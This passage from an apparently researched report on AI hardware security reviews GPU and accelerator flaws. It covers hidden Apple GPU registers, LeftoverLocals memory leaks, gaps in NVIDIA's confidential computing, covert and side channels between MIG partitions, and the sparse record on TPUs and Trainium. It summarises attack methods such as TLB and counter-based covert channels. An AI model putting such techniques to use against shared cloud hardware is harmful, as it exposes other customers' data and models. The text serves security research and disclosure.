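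Boris Larin of Kaspersky presented the details in December 2023. He concluded that the registers belonged to a processor that controls the GPU, and found that the attack supported Apple chips from the A12, launched in September 2018, to the A16. He suspected that Apple or its factories used the registers for debugging or testing, but he couldn't explain how the attackers had learned about them. The attackers might have experimented patiently or obtained internal documents.

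In this case, secrecy hurt the defenders more. The attackers knew what the registers did, while Kaspersky had to work it out from an attack already in use. Apple fixed the problem by blocking access to those addresses in an update, so it could probably have blocked them easily before the attack. A public manual might have prompted someone to ask why the registers were accessible. Apple could also have found the problem by reviewing which test functions still worked on the phones it sold, without publishing anything.

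Attackers have exploited closed GPU firmware as well. The Adreno GPU in Qualcomm's phone chips runs microcode, firmware that interprets the commands programs send to the GPU. In June 2025 Qualcomm announced two flaws in this microcode, CVE-2025-21479 and CVE-2025-21480, which let a program run unauthorised commands and corrupt memory. Google's Android security team had reported them in January, and Google's Threat Analysis Group had indications of "limited, targeted exploitation". Attackers may also have used a third flaw, in the Adreno driver.

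Some of the affected phone chips had been on sale for about two and a half years. Qualcomm didn't explain in its announcement how the attackers had found the flaws, so it is hard to tell how much the lack of documentation slowed them. Volunteers working on an open-source Adreno driver had already decoded much of the microcode's instruction set. A missing permission check is the sort of mistake that any attacker or defender reading the code could notice.

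### A leak that researchers found without a manual

Researchers can sometimes find a flaw in a chip without knowing how the chip works. Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf, of the security company Trail of Bits, used two short programs to find a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which they published in January 2024.

Each computing unit in a GPU has a small, fast local memory that programs use as scratch space. The researchers ran one program that filled this memory with known values, then a second program that read the memory without writing to it first. If the second program found the known values, the GPU hadn't cleared the memory between programs.

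The test found data leaks in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, which had been on sale for just over a year, the researchers could recover about 181 MB of leftover data each time someone else queried a language model with 7 billion parameters, enough to reconstruct the model's answers. The attacker only had to run a program on the same GPU.

AMD publishes far more about its instructions than NVIDIA does, yet AMD's GPUs had the flaw and NVIDIA's didn't. Publishing instruction manuals therefore doesn't necessarily prevent even a simple leak, though one flaw isn't enough to conclude that openness makes chips less secure. AMD would have helped more by stating whether its GPUs cleared local memory between programs, which customers could then have checked with a test like Sorensen and Khlaaf's.

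### How much the long delays prove

The cases differ in how long the flaws stayed out of public view and in how much a manual would probably have mattered:

| Case | Product launch to publication | Who found it | Access needed | Likely effect of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer on the RTX A6000 | About 4½ years for GPUHammer, nearly 6 for GPUThor | University researchers | Program on the GPU | Faster attacks, but earlier warning about ECC |
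| Falcon flaw in the CMP 170HX | Nearly 5 years | University researcher | Control of the host | Source code might have exposed the mistake |
| GA100 glitch | About 5 years after the mining card, 6½ after the A100 | Independent engineer | Physical access | Mostly easier unlocking |
| Operation Triangulation | About 5 years | Attackers, then Kaspersky | Message to the phone, plus other flaws | Might have exposed the registers sooner |
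| Adreno microcode flaws | About 2½ years on some chips | Google reported them, and attackers may have found them first | Program using the phone's GPU | Unclear |
| LeftoverLocals | About 1 year on the RX 7900 XT | Security company researchers | Program on the same GPU | Very little |

Some of these delays may be long enough to satisfy a vendor, since data-centre operators often replace GPUs after about five years and an attack that arrives in the sixth may do limited harm. But the delay before publication doesn't measure how long an attacker would need. Operation Triangulation had victims years before Kaspersky presented its findings. A long delay may also mean only that nobody cared enough to look. Few people had reason to unlock a mining card until its memory became valuable for running AI models.

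Vendors have a better argument in Rowhammer. Researchers described it in CPU memory in 2014, and nobody published Rowhammer bit flips in a discrete GPU's memory until 2025. NVIDIA's hidden address mapping may have delayed attackers for those eleven years.

Secrecy probably contributed to the difference between CPUs and GPUs, since Lin and colleagues had to develop a new way to find GPU memory rows without physical addresses. But CPU researchers also faced undocumented address mappings and an undocumented form of TRR. They had worked out the mappings by 2016 and defeated TRR by 2020, so secrecy can't explain the whole difference.

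GPU memory was also harder to attack for reasons unrelated to secrecy. GDDR6, the memory in the A6000, reached the market only in 2018. It refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds, half the usual time for DDR4, so an attacker has less time to disturb a row. Researchers also had less reason to try before companies began to rent out GPUs and run valuable AI models on them. After GPUHammer showed that the attack was possible, researchers raised the number of bit flips on the same model of card from 16 to 114,488 per gigabyte in about a year. That speed suggests that the shortage of researchers had mattered more than the difficulty of any one hidden detail. Anderson's bank processors also went through a long quiet period followed by a rush of attacks.

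Vendors can also reply that secrecy's successes go unrecorded, because nobody writes a paper when a criminal gives up after three weeks of failed timing tests. The published cases are all ones where secrecy failed, so they can't show what proportion of attackers it stopped. They do show that secrecy doesn't stop everyone, and they suggest that it is least effective against people with time, money or a card of their own. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary criminals, who may prefer easier targets.

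The same gap in the evidence affects the case for openness. Attackers who succeed and stay quiet leave no public trace either, and Operation Triangulation shows that they can go unnoticed for years.

Vendors have some of the missing evidence, because their security teams know which hardware flaws they found themselves, when they found them, and whether outsiders later reported the same ones. If NVIDIA had found 50 flaws in a GPU generation, outsiders had reported only two of them after five years, and there were no signs that attackers had used the others, that would support the case that secrecy works. If outsiders had found 30 of them, secrecy would have offered little protection. NVIDIA could publish such totals for retired products without describing any circuits.

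## Can buyers check the isolation they are sold?

NVIDIA offers two kinds of isolation to customers who rent GPUs in the cloud. GPU confidential computing is meant to protect a customer's data from the cloud provider, and MIG is meant to separate customers who share a chip. Customers can check that a GPU is genuine and runs firmware NVIDIA has approved, but checking whether the design isolates them as promised is much harder. Researchers have found gaps in both kinds of isolation.

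### How confidential computing works

NVIDIA's design assumes that whoever runs the host machine may be an attacker who controls its operating system, alters the traffic between CPU and GPU, tries to install new GPU firmware, or moves the GPU from one customer to another. The design doesn't cover an owner who switches the machine off or cuts open the chip package to probe the memory inside. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, explains that the H100 protects its own memory with access controls instead of encryption because the design excludes this kind of probing.

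The protection starts with a chain of signed boot steps. According to an NVIDIA engineer whom Gu and colleagues cite, the GPU's security processors start in the order FSP, GSP, SEC2. Some machines have a separate security chip that checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP does so itself. The FSP runs a signed start-up program on the GSP, and that program checks and loads the GSP's main firmware. Outsiders can't observe how the GSP then starts SEC2, because this happens entirely inside the GPU.

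During start-up, the GPU and the driver in the customer's virtual machine use the SPDM protocol to agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 session keys from it: six for the GSP, six for SEC2, and 32 for the eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU. The copy engines also count their messages, so an attacker who records an encrypted message can't usefully send it again.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it in a protected region, which can occupy about 90% of the GPU's memory.

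Host administrators can normally read and change the GPU's control registers through a window in the machine's address space. Confidential mode puts most of these registers behind a firewall and blocks direct access to the protected memory, but it leaves some registers open so that the host can still manage the card.

### What attestation proves

NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU when it makes the chip. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware (cryptographic hashes that change if anyone alters the firmware) to create a second key, which it uses to sign the attestation report.

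Software in the customer's virtual machine then makes three checks:

1. It follows a chain of certificates from the GPU up to NVIDIA, using its own copy of NVIDIA's top certificate so that a compromised driver can't supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of them.
2. It checks the signature on the report.
3. It compares the measurements in the report with the values NVIDIA publishes for that version of the firmware and driver.

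If everything matches, the customer knows that the GPU is a real NVIDIA GPU running unaltered firmware that NVIDIA released, with the expected security settings. The check can also catch old firmware with a known flaw, if NVIDIA has withdrawn its approval of that version.

However, a matching measurement doesn't show that the approved firmware is sound. NVIDIA had signed the start-up program that Jon Pry exploited on the CMP 170HX, even though the program lacked a length check. If the H100's firmware contained a similar mistake, every H100 with that version would still report the values NVIDIA expects. The measurements also cover only firmware and settings, so they can't reveal a leak in the circuits, such as one through a cache that two customers share.

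All three checks depend on NVIDIA's keys, online services and reference values, so they are much more useful to a customer who distrusts the cloud company than to one who distrusts NVIDIA.

### An outside inspection of the H100

Gu and colleagues examined how well confidential computing protects data on an H100. They couldn't read the GPU's firmware, so they combined NVIDIA's broadly worded patents, their own logging of the open driver code, and intercepted traffic. They intercepted the traffic by copying the shared memory from the host's side and by replacing the encryption library that CUDA uses with a version that recorded each call. To label the messages between the driver and the GSP, they took the codes for 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's software development kit.

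The team tested the register firewall with a program that played the part of a hostile host. It read the whole 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, in normal mode and again in confidential mode:

| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 locations) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

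The number of locations that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, so the firewall hides nearly everything, as NVIDIA says it does. But NVIDIA doesn't publicly document its control registers, and only a few of their names appear in the open code, so the team couldn't tell what the remaining values meant. They might be harmless facts about the card, or they might reveal something about the customer's work. The scan only read the registers, so it didn't show whether a host could change any of them. The team asked NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them.

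The researchers then identified six paths along which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU, and looked for gaps in each:

| Data path | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Commands from the driver to the GSP | The driver encrypts the commands, but the host can read and change the information that organises them |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | The time a transfer takes gives away whether it is large or small |
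| Reports of memory faults | The host can see when a new fault occurs, which the team considers a low risk |
| Unified memory, which lets the CPU and GPU share addresses | SEC2's command queue is unprotected, though signatures should stop the host from forging commands |
| Erasing of freed memory | The host can read the erase commands and tamper with the signals that an erase has finished |
| CUDA | Unknown |

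The path that carries commands to the GSP is one example of how an attacker might use such a gap. The driver doesn't encrypt the pointers that mark the next command. A hostile host couldn't read or forge a command, but by changing those pointers it might make the GSP skip commands, repeat them or run them out of order.

The timing leak is much weaker. The team recorded 4,394 transfers and found that those of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer. An observer would learn roughly how much data had moved but nothing about its contents.

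Gu and colleagues don't report recovering any customer's data through these gaps. They attribute the gaps to older parts of NVIDIA's software that don't meet the stricter requirements of confidential computing and that NVIDIA has to update one by one. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed information as well.

The CUDA path carries what customers most want to protect, including training data, model weights and program code. The team saw CUDA's closed driver fetch session keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, but couldn't see what the driver encrypted with them, so it could only list what NVIDIA would need to protect. This path may well be sound, but the team found at least a minor gap in all five paths it could inspect, which is some reason to check the sixth. Decompiling the software would settle the question, but NVIDIA's licence forbids users to do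 so.

NVIDIA itself has disclosed another limit. According to Gu and colleagues, the company said in a 2025 presentation that when a customer uses several Hopper GPUs together, the GPUs don't encrypt the data they send directly to each other, because encryption would slow them down. Customers who know this can decide whether it matters to them.

### Shared hardware behind MIG partitions

Customers who rent a MIG partition rely on NVIDIA's statement that each partition has its own path through the memory system. NVIDIA's documents name several parts that MIG divides, including the last-level cache and the memory controllers. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), Zhang, Allen and colleagues looked at a part the documents didn't mention, the GPU's translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent address translations.

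The researchers couldn't map the GPU's three levels of TLBs by timing alone, because finding a translation takes about as long in one level as in another. Instead, they changed an address in the page table while the TLB still held the old translation. The GPU would then go to the new address only if the TLB had discarded the old translation, so they could tell whether it was still there. To make these changes, they first had to work out the page table's format from pieces of driver code and a single NVIDIA document about an older generation.

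Researchers mapped the TLBs of a whole GPU and then repeated the tests inside a MIG partition. If MIG had divided the last-level TLB, that TLB should have looked different from inside a partition, but the results were the same. Further tests confirmed that all the partitions shared it.

The researchers used this to build a covert channel between partitions. The sender pushed the receiver's translations out of one half of the TLB to send a 0 and out of the other half to send a 1. The receiver detected which half had changed by timing its memory accesses, which took over 1,250 cycles when the translation was missing and under 850 when it was there. On an A100 in a commercial cloud, where the team had rented three partitions under separate accounts, the channel carried about 31,000 bits per second with 99.8% accuracy. The rate fell to about 25,000 bits per second when the sender's partition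 was also training a neural network.

At 31,000 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a hundredth of a second to send, and a 1 GB model about three days. However, the attacker needs a malicious program inside the victim's partition to send the data, for example one hidden in a machine learning framework. The researchers also tried a side channel, which needs no such program, but their preliminary test only identified which of six frameworks a neighbour was using.

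Zhang and colleagues reported their finding to NVIDIA in October 2022. The company opened a ticket, but the team had heard nothing more when it published the paper in November 2023. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), co-written by an NVIDIA researcher, supports the finding. It reports that sharing the TLB slows down programs in neighbouring partitions.

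NVIDIA has since reported that its Hopper GPUs mitigate the TLB leak, according to *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a separate team led from the University of Rochester. NVIDIA's documents also describe side channels through the cache as mitigated in the Hopper version of MIG. The team tested this version and confirmed that a program in one partition can't push another partition's data out of the cache.

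NVIDIA's profiler, which counts hardware events, revealed another kind of interference. A test program that barely used memory appeared to make many extra cache requests when a neighbouring partition was active. The cause was memory barriers, which make the GPU finish earlier memory operations before later ones. A barrier in one partition slightly delayed a particular type of memory read in the others, and on Hopper the GPU issues barriers whenever a program launches work on it. A neighbour could therefore detect those launches by measuring how long its own reads took. It could use the pattern of launches to identify which language model the victim was running and estimate the length of the prompt and answer, if the model handled one prompt at a time.

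NVIDIA didn't give the *Behind Bars* team any details of a fix for Hopper, but said that its newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger isolation, which weakens the signal. The researchers also wanted to test MIG together with confidential computing, which NVIDIA's white paper lists as an official configuration, but they couldn't because NVIDIA hadn't yet released the driver for it.

### Migration counters on the GH200

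Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh described two more leaks between MIG partitions in *PAGE404* (October 2026). They studied the GH200, a module joining an NVIDIA CPU to a Hopper GPU so closely that the GPU can use the CPU's memory directly. The hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of that memory. By default, when the count reaches 256, the driver moves the page in question to the GPU's own memory, where access is faster.

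The hardware has a limited pool of these counters, and the researchers tested whether MIG divides it. One program read a page 254 times, two reads short of the threshold. A second program then read many other pages to make the hardware assign counters to them, and the first program read its page twice more. If the page moved, its counter had survived; if it stayed, the hardware had given the counter to another region and lost the count.

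The page usually stopped moving once the second program had read about 360 to 380 other pages. This also happened when the two programs ran in separate MIG partitions, which showed that the partitions shared one pool.

To learn the size of the pool, the researchers needed to test the same physical page repeatedly, but a page normally gets a new physical address when it returns to CPU memory. They changed the driver code that NVIDIA opened in 2022 so that each page kept its address. They then found 256 counters, in eight sets of 32, each covering a 2 MB region. The earlier figure was higher because some pages lay in the same region and shared a counter. The open driver code was therefore much more useful here than it was to the researchers who studied GPU cores and memory rows.

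An attacker doesn't need the modified driver. The researchers built one covert channel from the counters, in which the sender either takes over the receiver's counter or leaves it alone. They built another from the driver, which serves all the partitions and takes longer to move a page when another customer keeps it busy:

| Covert channel | Bits per second | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counters, using one set | 8,500 | 1.5% |
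| Counters, using two sets | 15,500 | About 5% |
| Delays in the driver | 8,100 | 4% |

The delay channel worked in only about half of all runs, but the same delays also made a side channel. A classifier the researchers trained on recorded delays could tell which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with up to 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained a classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's. For one small model handling a single prompt at a time, they could estimate how many tokens it processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They could also identify programs that used only the CPU.

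The counters were less revealing as a side channel because they register only programs that keep data in CPU memory. The researchers had to modify their test programs to do this.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it didn't consider them a security issue. It said that the leaked information is coarse and that customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, the connection that carries data between processors. The researchers reply that their attacks don't require a shared NVLink connection, because activity in the shared driver is enough to cause measurable delays.

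NVIDIA is right that the side channels are coarse. They reveal which model someone runs and roughly how much text it handles, but not the text itself. The researchers suggest, as future work, a finer attack that would estimate how many times a victim had accessed a region of memory. NVIDIA's description fits the covert channels less well, because a malicious program could use them to send any data it had obtained.

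The argument about NVLink is harder to assess. If NVIDIA means that customers who distrust each other shouldn't share a GH200, the leaks matter much less, but customers would need to know this before renting a partition. The researchers assumed that each customer had a partition and a container, a lightweight package for running software, and that all customers shared one driver. They describe this as the strongest separation available on the GH200, because NVIDIA's system for giving each customer a separate driver doesn't support the GH200's type of CPU.

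Separate drivers might not solve the whole problem either. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite another study, *MIGraine*, which found leaks between MIG partitions even when each belonged to a separate virtual GPU. They recommend dividing the counters between partitions, as MIG already does with other hardware.

### What customers can test for themselves

The three MIG teams released their code, so a cloud company, or a customer with enough expertise, can test a GPU for these particular leaks. Such a test can reveal a known leak or show that one method of attack doesn't work, but it can't show that MIG separates everything else, because the tester has to know which parts to examine.

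Wang and Oswald similarly conclude in their survey, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), that vendors' lack of transparency "impedes systematic evaluation". In the MIG studies, for example, each team did at least a full research paper's worth of work on one part of the chip or one unexplained effect, and each found something that NVIDIA had left out of its account of MIG. A customer deciding whether to rent a partition can't do that much work on every component.

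Customers also can't easily notice an attack in progress. Researchers have proposed tools that detect GPU side channels by monitoring performance counters, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that MIG gives each partition its own counters. So a tool in the victim's partition would probably miss an attacker in another one.

### How PixelVault's designers misjudged the GPU

Missing documentation can also mislead people building defences. PixelVault was a research design for protecting encryption keys inside an NVIDIA GPU. It kept a master key in the GPU's registers, where the key was supposed to stay secret even if an attacker took full control of the computer. *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2017) showed that three of PixelVault's assumptions about the hardware were false.

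PixelVault's designers assumed nobody could replace a program while it ran from the GPU's instruction cache, which holds copies of the program's instructions. NVIDIA offered no public function for clearing that cache, but Zhu and colleagues found control registers that could clear it, including one function they believed nobody had documented before. They used these registers to turn a running program's additions into subtractions. An attacker could use the same method to make PixelVault run code that revealed the key.

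The designers also assumed that nobody could read the registers after a program ended. They had tested this by running another program afterwards, which found nothing. Zhu and colleagues could still recover the old values with a modified version of NVIDIA's debugger, as long as another task from the same process was running on the GPU.

The third assumption was that a debugger couldn't stop and inspect a running program unless the programmer had prepared it for debugging. This was true of CUDA 4.2, which PixelVault used, but NVIDIA removed the restriction in CUDA 5.0. Zhu and colleagues wrote a small encryption program that imitated part of PixelVault, then read the program's secret key while it ran.

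Researchers with a better design could still struggle to test it. Graviton, a 2018 proposal for confidential computing on GPUs, required changes to the processor that handles a GPU's commands. According to Gu and colleagues, its designers couldn't change NVIDIA's closed hardware, so they had to evaluate it by emulation. NVIDIA could later build confidential computing into Hopper because it controlled both the hardware and the firmware.

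Better manuals would have helped PixelVault's designers with the instruction cache and the registers, but even a complete description of CUDA 4.2 would have supported their assumption about the debugger. They needed to know which restrictions the hardware enforced permanently and which ones NVIDIA could remove in its next software release.

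## What the thin public record on TPUs and Trainium means

Researchers have published attacks on the memory, firmware, fuses and partitions of GPUs. They have published very little about custom AI chips such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, although these chips run some of the world's most valuable AI models. Custom chips may have fewer flaws than GPUs, or few researchers may have looked for them.

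### The vulnerability record

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, rents out Trainium and Inferentia, a chip for running trained models. Customers use both through the Neuron driver, which they install on the machines they rent. Web searches on 6 December 2026 found no CVE record for either chip, the driver or Google's cloud TPUs. Such searches can miss entries in a database as large as CVE's, so some records may exist.

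The small TPU in Google's Pixel phones does have CVE records, including three from June 2026 alone:

| Product | Hardware | Firmware | Host software | Location not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cloud TPUs | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Trainium and Inferentia | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| TPU in Pixel phones, June 2026 only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

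Google's *Pixel Update Bulletin* (2026) rates one of the three flaws as critical but lists it only under "EdgeTPU". OSV, a public vulnerability database, has more detail on the other two. *PUB-A-494623587* (2026) describes a calculation that could overflow and make the firmware write outside its own memory. *PUB-A-467353904* (2026) describes a flaw in the driver, which could keep using memory it had already released.

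The security company CertiK found the firmware flaw and the critical one. Its *AI Security Must Go Beyond the Model* warns that attackers might get past the barrier between Android and the TPU and read data stored on the chip. But an attacker would already need full control of the phone's operating system to use the firmware flaw, which limits the danger. The records are more useful as evidence that TPU firmware can contain ordinary programming mistakes, and that outsiders find them when they can buy the device.

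NVIDIA's GPU driver has enough CVE records for SemiAnalysis' *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security* to chart them by quarter. AWS republishes these records for customers who use NVIDIA GPUs on its version of Linux. In one of them, AWS's *CVE-2026-24197* (2026), a flaw in how the driver sets up MIG partitions could corrupt data or make the GPU hang. AWS's advisory *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-289* (2026) covers several more driver flaws.

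Public vulnerability records also cover the drivers for AI accelerators that AMD and Intel sell. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260325173* (2026) describes a flaw in AMD's driver that could let a local user corrupt memory, and AWS's *CVE-2026-20786* (2026) describes one in Intel's that could stop the system working. All these flaws are in host software, which customers have to update themselves, so vendors have a practical reason to announce them. That reason doesn't apply to a chip in the vendor's own data centre.

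### Three flaws in Amazon's Neuron driver

The Neuron driver has had security flaws even though it seems to have no CVE records. AWS's *Component Release Notes for Neuron Runtime* thanks Shaul Ben Hai, of the security company SentinelOne, for reporting three that AWS fixed in February 2026:

- The driver didn't check some requests to move data, so a bad request could crash the operating system and force the customer to restart the machine.
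- A program could read the chip's control registers outside the permitted range.
- A check on memory accesses could fail when a number became too large for 64 bits and wrapped round to a small one, as an old car's mileage counter returns to zero. A program could then reach memory that the check was meant to protect.

AWS's notes on releases from December 2024 to August 2026 don't mention a CVE number for these flaws or any others. *AWS — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, a third-party list, shows 30 records published between December 2025 and April 2026, none of them for Neuron. But the list omits a 17 April record for a flaw in a different AWS product, which the dbugs page *Shaul Ben-Hai* credits to the same researcher, so the lack of a Neuron record there proves little. Dbugs doesn't credit him with a Neuron record either.

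The Neuron driver seems to qualify for CVE records under AWS's policy. According to AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*, Amazon issues them for software that customers download and for open-source software it manages. Amazon issued one in 2026 for a tool that installs software for another kind of accelerator card, as thenote.app's *CVE-2026-85028* reports. AWS may have regarded the Neuron flaws as less serious because the driver runs on a machine rented by one customer, so an attacker might harm only that customer. But a customer who lets several people run programs on the machine would still want to know about the flaws. Many companies use scanners that look for known CVE numbers, so they could miss an old Neuron driver.

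AWS has also acknowledged hardware bugs in its chips. On Trainium and Inferentia2, one bug makes numerical errors "sticky", so an error can stay on record after its cause has gone. This led to false reports, so AWS turned off numerical error reporting by default in July 2025. It also changed the driver to work around a bug in the hardware that prepares data transfers.

AWS describes these as reliability problems, and they may be nothing more. But if a sticky error can pass from one program to the next, it could carry a little information between them, which would be a security concern. AWS's short description doesn't include enough detail to tell whether this can happen.

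Searches for Trainium also return results unrelated to the chip's design. In a May 2026 bulletin about Linux kernel flaws, AWS (2026) mentioned Trainium and Inferentia because it had updated the ready-made system images that customers use with them. Counting such bulletins would overstate the number of known flaws in Amazon's chips.

### What Google and AWS publish about their chips

AWS documents some of Trainium's internals in more detail than NVIDIA documents SASS. The Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI) lets customers write low-level programs for the chip, and its architecture guides describe the four kinds of computing engine in each core and the on-chip memories that programs manage directly. The NKI manual gives estimated cycle counts for many instructions. In May 2026, AWS (2026) released NKI 0.4.0 with 22 new ready-made programs, and it now provides reference versions of 29 such programs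 in the AI framework PyTorch.

An outsider can write careful timing tests from this material. But it is written for people who want faster programs, and they have little need to know how the chip starts up or checks its firmware. AWS's August 2026 driver reports the health of a "firmware service processor", so Trainium evidently has one. A security researcher would want to know what that processor controls and whether it accepts only signed code.

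The same release improved the error messages for a "scrub" of the chip's main memory. If the scrub erases one customer's data before the next customer uses the chip, it would prevent the kind of leak that LeftoverLocals exposed in AMD's GPUs. AWS could help by stating when the scrub happens and which of the chip's memories it covers.

Google has described several TPU generations in research papers, usually some years after the chips entered service. A 2017 paper by Norman Jouppi and colleagues explains that the first TPU had 65,536 small multiplying units, 28 MB of on-chip memory managed directly by software, and no caches like those in CPUs and GPUs. A 2023 paper on the fourth generation explains how optical switches connect 4,096 chips into one supercomputer.

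These papers are about speed, cost and energy. They help a researcher guess where customers might share hardware, but they aren't manuals for the chips Google rents out today. The library that Google supplies to run programs on TPUs is a closed binary, and there is no public manual for the machine instructions the library produces. An outsider therefore starts out knowing less about a TPU's instructions than about Trainium's, and little about the firmware of either.

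### What studies of related chips show

Aydin Aysu and other researchers at NC State University carried out two of the closest studies. In *TPUXtract*, Aysu and colleagues attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that developers can buy on a circuit board. They used a probe near the chip to record its electromagnetic emissions while it ran an AI model.

Each layer of a model produces a pattern of emissions that depends on the layer's type and size. The researchers worked through the model one layer at a time, comparing each layer's pattern with those of candidate layers they ran themselves. They identified the layers' settings with 99.91% accuracy, even in models they hadn't seen before. This would let a competitor copy a model's structure, but not its trained weights.

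A customer who rents a cloud TPU can't hold a probe near it, so the attack doesn't show that one customer could spy on another. It is more relevant to people who handle the hardware, such as dishonest employees of the cloud company. Even they would have to probe a much larger chip in a crowded server, and nobody has shown that the method would work there.

The attack in the other study, GATEBLEED, needs no physical access. According to NC State University's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, the researchers studied Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), an AI accelerator inside some Intel server CPUs. To save power, the CPU switches off parts of the accelerator when it is idle. The next calculation then takes longer because those parts have to power back on, and another program can measure the delay.

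Some AI models do different amounts of work for different inputs. For example, a model might stop early when it is confident of its answer, which is more likely with data it saw in training. This changes when the accelerator is idle, so the delays reveal information about the data. The researchers could tell whether an input had been part of the training data with 81% accuracy. In models that send each input to one of several specialised sub-networks, they identified the chosen sub-network every time.

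GATEBLEED notes that almost every major chip maker switches off idle parts of its processors, which is a reason to test other accelerators for the same leak. But Intel's AMX accelerator, where the leak was found, is inside a CPU core, where programs from different users may take turns. A cloud TPU or Trainium chip is a separate device that usually works for one customer at a time, so an attacker might have no way to measure the delay. We can't tell from the AMX result whether such a way exists.

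### NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute

The security company NCC Group came closer to Google's data-centre TPUs in 2025, when Google hired it to review Private AI Compute. This service processes private data from a user's phone in Google's cloud and is meant to stop even Google's administrators from seeing that data. The AI model runs on what Google calls a hardened TPU platform.

Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project:

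| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Review of the overall architecture, including the TPU platform | 21 |
| Encryption and attestation between parts of the service | 20 |
| Front-end server, a relay that hides users' internet addresses, software log and outgoing connections | 44 |
| Public report | 15 |

The TPU platform appears only in the first item, alongside five other parts of the system. If the consultants had divided those 21 days evenly, the platform would have received three and a half days. The report lists no tests of the chip or its firmware, and the consultants relied on documents and code that Google supplied.

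They did find problems elsewhere, most notably a timing leak in the relay that might reveal who had sent a request under certain conditions, and ways to overload parts of the service. NCC Group considered the leak hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many users would hide the pattern. These findings reveal little about TPUs, but they show that outside reviewers can find flaws that the company's own staff had missed or left in place.

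Anderson and colleagues also explain that a chip needs unencrypted access to the data it processes, so its designer could add a hidden way to copy that data out. Cryptographers can in theory compute on data without decrypting it, but a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation than the tasks this method can handle. NCC Group therefore concluded that users have to trust the hardware vendor.

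In Google's design, user data can leak only if the TPU hardware or one of two central systems, which issue permissions and hold encryption keys, allows it. NCC Group judged that the service protects users strongly from rogue employees, unless Google as a whole decides to expose their data. It based the TPU part of that judgement on a review of the architecture. An undiscovered mistake in the chip could weaken the protection even if no one at Google meant to expose data.

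### How much a lack of findings can prove

A lack of published flaws is good evidence of security only if enough people have looked properly. Suppose a chip has a serious flaw and each study has a one-in-two chance of finding it. Two studies would both miss it 25% of the time, but thirty would all miss it only about once in a billion times. If the chip is hard to study and each team has only a one-in-ten chance, thirty failures are less surprising:

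| Number of studies | All miss the flaw, if each has a 1 in 2 chance | All miss the flaw, if each has a 1 in 10 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 30 | About 1 in a billion | 4% |

The result should also depend on what people believed beforehand. Someone who thought the chip had a 50% chance of having a flaw should lower that estimate to 20% after two studies of the first kind find nothing, but keep it at 50% if there are no studies. For cloud TPUs and Trainium, the public evidence is much closer to no studies than to thirty, because NCC Group didn't test the chip and Ben Hai's report was about the driver.

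Researchers may have examined these chips, found nothing and didn't publish. Google and Amazon also test their own chips, and their teams may have done the equivalent of thirty good studies. If so, the chips could deserve more trust than the public record justifies, but customers can't tell. The calculation also assumes that the studies are independent. If thirty teams used the same timing test, they could all miss a flaw that a different test would reveal.

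### Simpler chips and fewer shared ones

Custom AI chips might well have fewer security flaws than GPUs. Google designed the first TPU for a narrow task and left out caches, which many side-channel attacks exploit. Google and Amazon also don't have to support decades of graphics software. But their chips still need firmware, drivers, memory controllers and fast links to other chips, and simplicity in one part doesn't make the others safe. AWS's August 2026 release alone fixed several bugs that could silently corrupt data. These bugs suggest that Trainium's software is complicated enough to contain security flaws, though the bugs themselves may not be security flaws.

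Customers rarely share these chips, which is a better explanation for part of the thin public record. The smallest Trainium and TPU machines that AWS and Google rent each include a whole chip. An attacker therefore can't rent half of a chip and spy on a customer in the other half, which researchers have done with MIG partitions. This would be a security advantage however well the chips are designed, because most of the GPU attacks need the attacker and victim to share a chip.

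Renting out whole chips doesn't remove every risk. Customers may still share the host machine and the links between chips, and each chip passes from one customer to the next. In services such as Private AI Compute, the same TPUs process requests from many people, and software has to keep those requests apart. Renting out whole chips also doesn't protect customers from a cloud company's own administrators.

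### Access to the chips and the terms of use

Researchers have much less access to cloud TPUs and Trainium chips than to GPUs. Anyone can rent a TPU or Trainium chip and time programs on it, but the cloud company controls the host machine and keeps the hardware. The researchers who unlocked NVIDIA's mining card needed control of the host or physical access, and both were easy to get because they could buy the card. Even the Rowhammer researchers in Toronto developed their attack on their own workstation before trying it on rented GPUs.

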